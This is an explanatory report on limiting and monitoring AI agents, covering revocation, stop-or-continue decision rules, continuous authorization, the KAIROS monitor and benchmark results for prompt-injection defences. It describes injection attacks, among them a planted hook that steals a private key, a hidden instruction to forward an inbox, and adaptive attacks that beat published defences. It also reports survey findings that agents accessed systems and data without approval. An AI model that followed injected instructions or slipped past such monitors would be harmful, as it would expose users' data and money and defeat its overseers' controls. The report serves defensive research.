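A principal may still be legally bound by an agent's actions after every service has enforced the revocation. Under the common-law rule of apparent authority, a principal who leads others to reasonably believe that an agent has authority can be bound by what the agent does. Apparent authority can outlast the agent's actual authority if the other party has no notice of the change. If a company's purchasing agent has ordered from the same supplier every week, and one more order leaves a queue after the company revokes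 the agent's access, the supplier might still be able to hold the company to that order. Courts developed the rule for human agents, and its application to AI agents is less settled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent was authorized to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for its actions. It cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, though that case didn't involve revoked authority. A principal who revokes an agent's access should still tell the agent's regular contacts, because they can't see the revocation themselves.

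## Choosing between stopping at once and letting the task finish

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. If the invoice agent stops after the bank has made the second payment but before the agent has recorded it, someone may pay that supplier again. Many alarms are also false. In the earlier example of a judge that checked 10,000 calls, only about 8% of the alarms were correct, so an operator who ended the run at every alarm would mostly interrupt legitimate work. The operator has milder options than ending the run, and the best one depends on how much harm the agent could still do and how much harm an interruption would cause.

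### From refusing one action to ending the run

| Response | Harm it prevents | Unfinished state it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action and explain why | The effect of that action | One missing step, which the agent may be able to replace |
| Remove write access but keep reading | Further changes | Any set of changes that the agent had only partly made |
| Ask a person | The effect of the action, if the person recognises the problem | The action and everything that depends on it wait for an answer |
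| Hold effects until a check is done | All the held effects, if the check fails | Later work may depend on a change that never happened |
| Let the agent reach a safe point, then stop | Everything after that point | Work that is incomplete but consistent |
| Undo | Lasting harm from changes that can be reversed | The earlier state, except for effects that nobody can reverse |
| End the run | Any further action by the run itself | Whatever was half done, and any work already handed to others |

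A refusal works well if the agent has another way to reach its goal. It works less well if something has misled the agent about its goal, because the agent may keep looking for other ways to reach it.

Taking away write access stops the agent from changing or deleting anything, but the agent can still read confidential files. It may also send their contents out in the address of a web request, so read-only access has to restrict web requests too.

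A safe point is a moment when the completed steps leave the system in a consistent state, such as just after a payment is recorded in the ledger. A builder has to mark these points in advance, because a monitor can't infer from a list of tool calls which steps belong together.

Undoing is the only response in the table that deals with effects that have already happened. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods. Some systems take a snapshot before any command whose effect is uncertain. Others give each tool a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. Compensation doesn't always restore the earlier state. A refund returns the money, but a supplier who has already shipped the goods still has to get them back, and no action makes a recipient forget an email.

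### A rule for when to stop

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent and *C* the cost of interrupting a legitimate task. The operator should stop the run if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The left side is the expected cost of continuing, and the right side is the expected cost of stopping. Suppose an alarm has an 8% chance of being right and an interruption costs £200:

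| | Harm of £5,000 | Harm of £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of continuing | 0.08 × £5,000 = £400 | 0.08 × £500 = £40 |
| Expected cost of stopping | 0.92 × £200 = £184 | 0.92 × £200 = £184 |
| Better choice | Stop | Continue |

With £5,000 at stake, the operator should stop even though the alarm is probably false. The two choices cost the same when the harm is £2,300. Solving the rule for *p* gives the lowest chance that justifies stopping:

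*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

The threshold is about 4% for the larger harm and 29% for the smaller one. An operator rarely knows *p* precisely, but often needs to know only whether it is above or below the threshold.

The harm *H* includes only what stopping can still prevent. If the agent has already sent a confidential file to a stranger, stopping won't undo the leak. The interruption cost *C* includes any repairs to half-finished work, so it changes from step to step. Under the rule, an interruption costs nothing when the alarm is right. If it costs £200 whether or not the alarm is right, the operator should compare *p* × *H* with the full £200. This doesn't change the choice in either example.

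Because *C* changes, it can be worth waiting for a safe point. Suppose stopping now costs £200, but stopping in two minutes costs £50. If the alarm is false, waiting saves £150, so the expected saving is 0.92 × £150 = £138. Waiting is better if the agent could do less than £138 / 0.08 = £1,725 of harm in those two minutes. A cap on payments can guarantee that the harm stays below this limit, which is another reason to put one in the task contract.

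### When narrowing access beats both

Narrowing access usually prevents only some of the harm, but it also interrupts less of the work. Let *s* be the share of the harm it prevents and *c* its cost if the alarm is false. Its expected cost is

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose removing the agent's write access prevents 90% of the harm. If the alarm is false, removing access costs £20, because the agent can keep reading and preparing its changes until someone restores it.

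| Response | Expected cost, harm of £5,000 | Expected cost, harm of £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | £400 | £40 |
| Stop | £184 | £184 |
| Remove write access | £58.40 | £22.40 |

Narrowing is the cheapest choice in both cases, and with these figures it stays the cheapest for any harm between about £256 and £20,700. For smaller harms, the alarm doesn't justify even a small interruption. For larger harms, the 10% that remains after narrowing is too much to risk.

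The result depends on whether the operator removes the access that could cause the harm. If the danger is that the agent will leak what it reads, removing write access might prevent only 10% of the harm. With £5,000 at stake, letting the task finish would then have an expected cost of £378.40, and stopping at once would be much cheaper.

### Authorization that continues during use

An operator can narrow an agent's access halfway through a task only if the system checks authorization more than once. Many systems check it at the start. Microsoft's Conditional Access, for example, checks its conditions before it issues an access token, and the token doesn't change if the agent later starts to behave suspiciously.

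Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model (UCON) repeats the access decision for as long as access continues. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) credits UCON with introducing this continuity, along with mutable attributes and obligations. A mutable attribute is a fact that can change during use, such as the money left in a budget. An obligation is an action required in return for access, such as recording each payment. Under UCON, the invoice agent could lose its access to the account if it exceeded its budget or failed to record a payment, even though the access was proper when it began.

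Shajari applies continuous authorization to the evidence that an agent is fit for its job. Suppose tests have shown that a trading agent performs well in calm markets, and the market then becomes chaotic. The agent hasn't changed and the test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply to the current market. Shajari's system could respond by lowering the agent's trading limits, requiring a person to approve each trade, or allowing the agent only to recommend trades. It can restore the agent's authority when new evidence supports doing so, but never beyond the ceiling the principal set.

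Such a change to the agent's authority must also apply to trades that the system has approved but not yet carried out. Each version of the authority therefore has a number, and an enforcement point rejects any queued trade approved under an earlier version, much as CommitGate refuses an outdated approval.

A change can narrow an agent's authority in one respect and widen it in another, as when an operator lowers the limit on each trade but stops requiring approval. Shajari doesn't count this as a contraction, because the agent can now make some trades it couldn't make before. The system passed its scenario tests, which used a simulated broker and covered only trading. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but they don't show whether it would reduce losses in a real market.

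### Microsoft's controls for tightening access in mid-task

Microsoft announced a commercial version of this approach on 19 October 2026. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presents the new controls as a way to contain the risk from agents and adapt their protection continuously. They have three main parts:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Dynamic Permissions | Gives an agent only the access its task requires, for as long as the task lasts |
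| Dynamic Agent Risk | Keeps a risk score for the agent up to date as it works |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Restricts the agent as the score rises |

*Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes a score that rises when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. The agent might first lose write access but keep read access. The system can also hold higher-impact actions until a person approves them. At the highest scores, it isolates or stops the agent. Other Microsoft agents can investigate a change in the score, then recommend containment or apply it themselves.

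EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) adds that the score can use signals from data, devices, cloud services and networks. An agent also can't receive authority that the employee responsible for it lacks. That limit alone would leave many agents with far more access than they need, since most employees can do much more than any one task requires.

A risk score corresponds roughly to *p* in the decision rule, so it isn't enough on its own to choose a response. The same score might justify stopping an agent that can move £5,000 but not one that can move £500. Holding higher-impact actions for approval partly takes this difference into account.

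The product was at an early stage a month later. Bradley tried the preview on 17 November and described it in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (2026). It could look for excessive permissions and offered a setting to correct them, but it didn't support many types of resource, and some applications showed only "Unable to check". Administrators could also list pairs of roles that one agent must not hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. Bradley points out that the new page doesn't demonstrate the whole process of assessing an agent's risk and restricting the agent while it works.

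### Holding effects while the agent continues

All these responses have to rely on the evidence available when the alarm is raised. Hempel and colleagues' system, KAIROS, can delay the decision until there is more evidence. Suppose an agent is setting up a software project, and an online guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so a monitor that refused them all would block ordinary work. But this guide comes from an attacker, and the hook is designed to steal the user's private key.

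KAIROS lets the agent install the hook in a temporary copy of the project. The agent continues working, and when it saves a new version of the code, the hook runs. When the hook tries to send the key to the attacker, KAIROS refuses the request. It then discards the hook, and the real project never changes.

The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and KAIROS checks every file operation and network request that crosses the machine's boundary. A script that the agent wrote therefore gets the same checks as an ordinary tool call. How KAIROS holds an effect depends on the kind of effect:

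| Effect | How KAIROS holds it |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | It makes the change in a copy that only the agent can use |
| A web request that changes something | It delays the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| A web request that fetches information | It can't let the agent continue without the reply, so it decides before sending the request |

KAIROS refuses an effect if one of the operator's rules forbids it. Otherwise, it checks whether the values that determine the effect, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. If both conditions hold, it releases the effect at once. If not, it sends the effect to a decision-maker, which can be a person or a language model. The decision-maker can release only effects that the policy left open, so it can't override a rule.

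Holding an effect changes the terms of the decision rule, because the harm can't happen while KAIROS holds the effect and the agent can keep working. Waiting therefore has little downside and may reveal whether the alarm is right. However, if KAIROS refuses the effect, it can discard the changed files but can't remove the agent's record of changing them from the model's context. It has to tell the agent what it refused, or the agent might continue as if the change had taken place.

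### What KAIROS achieved in tests

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the decision-maker. They also tested a strict version that refused every effect the policy left open.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
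| Strict version | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

The policy provided the security, while holding effects and consulting the decision-maker doubled the number of tasks completed. Without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the decision-maker, which wrongly refused only one of the rest. Calls to the decision-maker increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them.

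The strict version removed both holding and the decision-maker, so the comparison doesn't show how much holding adds. A system that consulted the same model immediately might have done almost as well on AgentDojo. Holding should help most when each step of an attack looks legitimate and only the sequence reveals the attack, as with the hook. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that no existing benchmark contains such attacks.

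The disadvantages of holding were clearer on AgentDyn, where the agent has to plan as it discovers new information. KAIROS reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual completion rate, compared with 62% for those with two or more. Later steps often need the real result of an earlier one, which a stand-in reply can't supply.

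KAIROS was less effective against attackers who could revise their injections over six rounds. These attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks worked on tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, because the decision-maker treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

The tests ran each configuration only once and used simulated tools. An adapter reported each tool call to KAIROS, so the security tests did not exercise the virtual machine's boundary. In separate speed tests, the boundary added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each web request. KAIROS can miss sensitive data if the agent disguises it, for example by encoding it before sending it.

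### Counting how often an agent needs approval

Releasing one effect in KAIROS doesn't make the underlying data trusted, so if the agent uses the same untrusted address five times, KAIROS may hold all five actions. When a person decides whether to release each one, these repeated decisions become a large part of the burden.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures of this cost. Let *v*(*i*) be the number of actions in task *i* that fail the policy check and therefore need a person's approval. The approval load is the total for all the tasks that the agent completes:

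load = sum of *v*(*i*) over completed tasks

The second measure, TCR@*k*, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

TCR@*k* = (completed tasks with *v*(*i*) ≤ *k*) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completing three with 0, 1 and 3 approvals and failing the fourth. Its load is 4. It completes 25% of the tasks without any approval, 50% with at most one each and 75% with at most three each.

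These measures correct an unfair comparison. Earlier studies usually counted a task as failed if the defence blocked a necessary action, but let the undefended agent take consequential actions freely. Many real agents ask for approval before such actions even without an information-flow defence. Counting those requests shows that a defence can also save work, because a person doesn't have to approve actions that pass the check.

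Kolluri and colleagues used the measures to test PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its planner the policy in advance, so the planner may open a variable containing untrusted data unnecessarily and then need approval for everything it does afterwards. PRUDENTIA's planner receives the policy for each tool and the current label on its context. Before it opens a variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make next.

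PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving actions. Suppose an untrusted email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again.

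But more depends on that question, because the user won't get a separate request when the agent acts on each item. If an attacker has added an eleventh item, the user has to notice it while reading the email. Both successful attacks on Randori, the agent written in LLMbda, depended on endorsed data. For confidential data, PRUDENTIA requires the user to approve each disclosure, because whether it is acceptable to share a secret usually depends on the recipient and the situation.

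The table shows the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five repetitions. PRUDENTIA's load follows from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

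Most of the reduction in approvals came from the labels and from FIDES's hidden variables. PRUDENTIA's main gain over FIDES with this model was that it completed 9 percentage points more tasks without approval. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA reduced the approval load much further, from 36.8 to 19.2, but completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

An agent can lower the load by failing more often, because the load counts only completed tasks. But this explains little of the difference between PRUDENTIA and FIDES, since PRUDENTIA needed only about half as many approvals per completed task.

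### When people approve without looking

An approval protects the principal only if the person giving it pays attention. People who receive many requests can develop confirmation fatigue and start accepting them without careful thought.

The decision rule shows how much this matters. Suppose asking a person costs £5 in time and delay, and the person always approves legitimate actions. If the person catches a share *r* of the harmful ones, the expected cost of asking is

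*p* × (1 − *r*) × *H* + £5

With an 8% chance of £5,000 in harm, asking a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions reduces the expected cost to £45, far below the £184 for stopping. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, like the paid testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the expected cost is about £351, almost as much as the £400 for letting the agent continue unchecked. Asking is better than stopping only if the reviewer catches more than about 55% of harmful actions.

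Kolluri and colleagues reply that information-flow checks reduce the number of questions and aren't subject to fatigue. A fixed program also determines when approval is required, so an attacker can't manipulate the model into skipping it. The attacker may still influence what the person reads in the request. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that requests show the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't change, but they leave the design of such requests to future work.

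The experiments with PRUDENTIA used no human reviewers and relied on the assumption that a person would approve the actions needed for a legitimate task and stop any that came from an injection. The results therefore show that PRUDENTIA produces fewer prompts, but not that people answer the remaining ones more carefully. Someone with just one email to endorse might read it closely, or might accept it as quickly as any other prompt.

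An agent that needs fewer approvals for security may still need them for other reasons. An information-flow check can establish that no untrusted data influenced a payment, but the agent may still have misunderstood the request or made up an amount. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. The principal may want to be asked before an expensive or irreversible action even when the labels permit it.

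## Testing whether the enforcement holds

A system that rarely asks for approval may be handling most cases safely on its own, or it may be letting harmful actions through. The number of requests alone doesn't show which, so testing whether a system holds agents to their purpose requires several measurements from the same runs.

### What to measure

| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Forbidden effects that took place | They show directly that the enforcement failed |
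| Uses of a grant after its revocation | A monitor may refuse new requests but still accept old references |
| Time from revocation to the last effect | Queued jobs and sub-agents may act after the agent's own token stops working |
| Legitimate actions blocked | They show where the rules are too narrow |
| Tasks completed | An agent that does nothing causes no forbidden effects |
| Approvals requested | Each one takes a person's time, and the person may approve without looking |

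The first measure should count changes to the mailbox, bank account or files, not the agent's attempts. AgentDojo counts one of its messaging attacks as successful if the attacker's tool call appears in the log, even if a monitor blocked the call, so Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had to correct those results by hand in *Progent*.

Someone also has to decide before the test which effects are forbidden. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because their system can't stop an attack that needs only permitted actions. That is reasonable, but it means their results don't cover such attacks.

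For revocation, Zhu and Cai recommend replaying old task references and withdrawing authority during a long-running action. If the withdrawal happens at time *t*_r, and the effects that depend on the old grant happen at times *t*₁ to *t_n*, the delay is

max(*t*₁, …, *t_n*) − *t*_r

The maximum delay matters more than the average, because a single late payment can cause harm. The test also has to run longer than the credential lasts, since a ten-minute test can't show that a one-hour credential has stopped working.

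Blocked actions and completed tasks need separate counts. An agent may work around ten refusals and still finish, or fail because of one.

All these figures need a comparison with an undefended agent, because almost any defence will look excellent against an attack that rarely succeeds anyway. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases.

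A small test can also produce a perfect score by luck. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*

After 10 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. After 300, it could be as high as about 1%. Repeating one scripted attack 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent attempts, because a fixed rule will give the same answer every time.

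### Changing one mechanism at a time

Most systems combine several mechanisms, so a comparison with an undefended agent can't show which mechanisms helped. The test of PORTICO avoided this problem by comparing it with a system that lacked only revocation.

*AGENTCAP* uses five small scenarios, each built around a different mechanism. In one, an agent with ambient authority made all three malicious calls prompted by an injection, while AGENTCAP blocked them and still completed the task. A third version, with only an expiry time and a budget, let eight calls through before the budget ran out, so limits on time and quantity were not enough in this scenario.

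The model, tasks and attacks have to stay the same too. If a new monitor arrives with a newer model, the newer model may be why fewer attacks succeed.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Most AgentDojo results come from a fixed set of attacks written before many of the defences existed, so they measure resistance to those particular attacks. An adaptive attacker instead designs an attack around the defence, observes what happens and tries again.

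Defences that stop fixed attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. One of these defences, also used by the agents in FORGE's AgentDojo test, repeats the user's request after untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.

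Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. By that standard, a defence that someone can break with a day on a computing cluster isn't secure, even if few attackers would make the effort.

The twelve defences relied on prompts, training or filters that look for malicious text. As Ma and colleagues point out, none of them limited the agent's actions from outside the model. The result still shows that a near-zero score against fixed attacks is weak evidence for any defence, but not that reference monitors fail.

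### How Progent limits tool calls

Progent, which VIGIL and KAIROS used for comparison, checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and allows or forbids calls whose arguments meet certain conditions. For example, it might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is `alice`. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email:

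| What the agent reads | Proposed change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow only a search for that email |
| The to-do list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack | Also allow reading recent emails, looking up the Slack account and posting there |
| The user's Slack name, `alice` | Restrict Slack messages to `alice` |
| Recent emails, one with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Allow sending email, if the injection fools the model |

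Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow. New rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones wouldn't. If so, the change needs approval. The restriction to `alice` therefore takes effect at once, but permission to send email requires approval first. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

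With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial rules alone reduced it to 2.5%. The main test simulated a careless user by approving every change automatically, so the solver's check never stopped the rules from widening. The result therefore depends on the rules the model wrote. Of the automatic versions Shi and colleagues tested, the one that refused all widening had the lowest attack success rate. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules.

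### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attack on the model that writes its rules. The planted text described the malicious action as a necessary and already authorised step, to try to get the model to add a rule allowing it. They ran the test three times using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule-writer.

| | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
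|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Successful attacks, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. The new wording made the request more plausible to the rule-writer but less forceful to the agent. The agent may have followed the request less often, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one.

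No attack succeeded on the office tasks even without Progent, so those tasks provide no evidence about it. The small model read the planted instructions but did not follow them, apparently because the tasks mostly involved finding and summarising information.

Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The three runs show that the result is repeatable, but the test covered only eight user tasks in each of the three areas and one attack template, so it doesn't show whether the result applies to other models or attacks. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same principle as Progent. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, which used GPT-4o, adaptive attacks also raised the attack success rate against Progent only slightly.

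### A broader adaptive test

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. Their benchmark, AutoDojo, uses a language model to rewrite each planted text over six rounds, guided only by how often earlier versions succeeded. The attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses, so this is a weaker attacker than the one Nasr and colleagues recommend. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo's banking, travel and messaging tasks:

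| Defence | How it works | Successful fixed attacks | Successful adaptive attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Removes text that looks like an injection | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan, with a model that judges departures from it | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
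| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that came from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Plans without untrusted text and tracks where arguments came from | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard had a perfect score against the fixed attack, but adaptive attacks against it succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded much less often against the systems that restrict actions.

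Progent's rate didn't rise in this table, but it rose with three of the other four models, for example from 1.5% to 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are also lower limits, because Ma and colleagues saved money by developing the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper model in the defence than the one in the final test. They also required every attack to be new, whereas a real attacker could reuse an old one that worked better.

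The wording of the user's request made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the request gave all the details, left some details to outside material, or let that material determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Against PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request gave all the details and 54.2% when it left the action open. With the same model, Progent's rate was no more than 10.1% in any group. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, attacks on Progent succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases where the request left the action open. An average can mask such a weakness, so a builder should test the kinds of request that users will make.

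### Harder tasks

A defence may do well on AgentDojo partly because the tasks are predictable. According to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and each includes helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. AgentDyn uses a fixed attack, so it is a harder test of useful work but not of resistance to an adaptive attacker. The results for GPT-4o were:

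| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it writes its program before the agent has read the instructions it needs. Progent's rule-writer struggled to choose the right permissions from a large set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until they blocked almost every useful tool.

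Some external monitors have done better on such tasks. In its makers' own test with GPT-4o, KAIROS let through as few AgentDyn attacks as Progent but completed about six times as many tasks under attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini, an agent using ROPE completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks without an attack, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, and only 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

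Li, Wen and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so their results don't show how many more tasks an agent could complete with a few approvals, which is what TCR@*k* measures.

Narisetty and colleagues identify an important attack they haven't yet tried, which uses only actions the agent is already allowed to take. One example is the supplier's email that makes the invoice agent pay two weeks early. A test that counts only forbidden tool calls would miss this kind of attack.

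### What a proof leaves to check

Shi and colleagues prove that Progent's rules can't widen between approvals. If *P*₀, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are successive sets of rules, then

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂)

The proof doesn't show that the initial rules, *P*₀, were right. If they let the agent pay anyone, an attacker can receive a payment without any widening of the rules, and the theorem still holds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that Progent checks tool calls but not the text the agent writes to its user.

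A proof may also apply to a different configuration from the one in the experiments, as with PACE's strict version. Even if the configuration matches, a builder has to check four assumptions in the system as installed:

| What may be wrong | Known example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Some actions bypass the monitor | Progent's proxy doesn't cover an agent's built-in tools | Attempt the same forbidden effect through every tool, the command line and a direct connection |
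| The first labels are wrong | Systems usually trust the user's message, but the user may have pasted in a stranger's text | Put harmless marked text everywhere an outsider can write, and inspect its label |
| A model wrote the wrong rules | Progent's rule-writer blocked most useful tools on AgentDyn | Generate the rules several times for the same request, and have a person compare them with its purpose |
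| A tool does something its description omits | A tool described as read-only may delete files | Run each tool on a test account and compare every change with its description |

On ASB, another benchmark of prompt injections, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools that the rule-writer allowed because their names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules that reflected which tools were trustworthy stopped all the attacks.

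These checks need repeating whenever someone adds a tool, changes the rule-writing model or connects a new source of data.

### What organisations can audit

An organisation can't count forbidden effects if it can't trace what its agents did. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. 70% said their organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

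Three in four surveyed organisations had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have seen or taken actions nobody had approved. Yet only a quarter of respondents listed explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any control.

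The survey relies on respondents' own assessments, and nobody tested their systems. Zorz interprets the results using comments from a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software for limiting connections between systems and so benefits from demand for such controls. Organisations that can't audit every action may also have missed some incidents, so the survey can't show how often agents exceed their authority.
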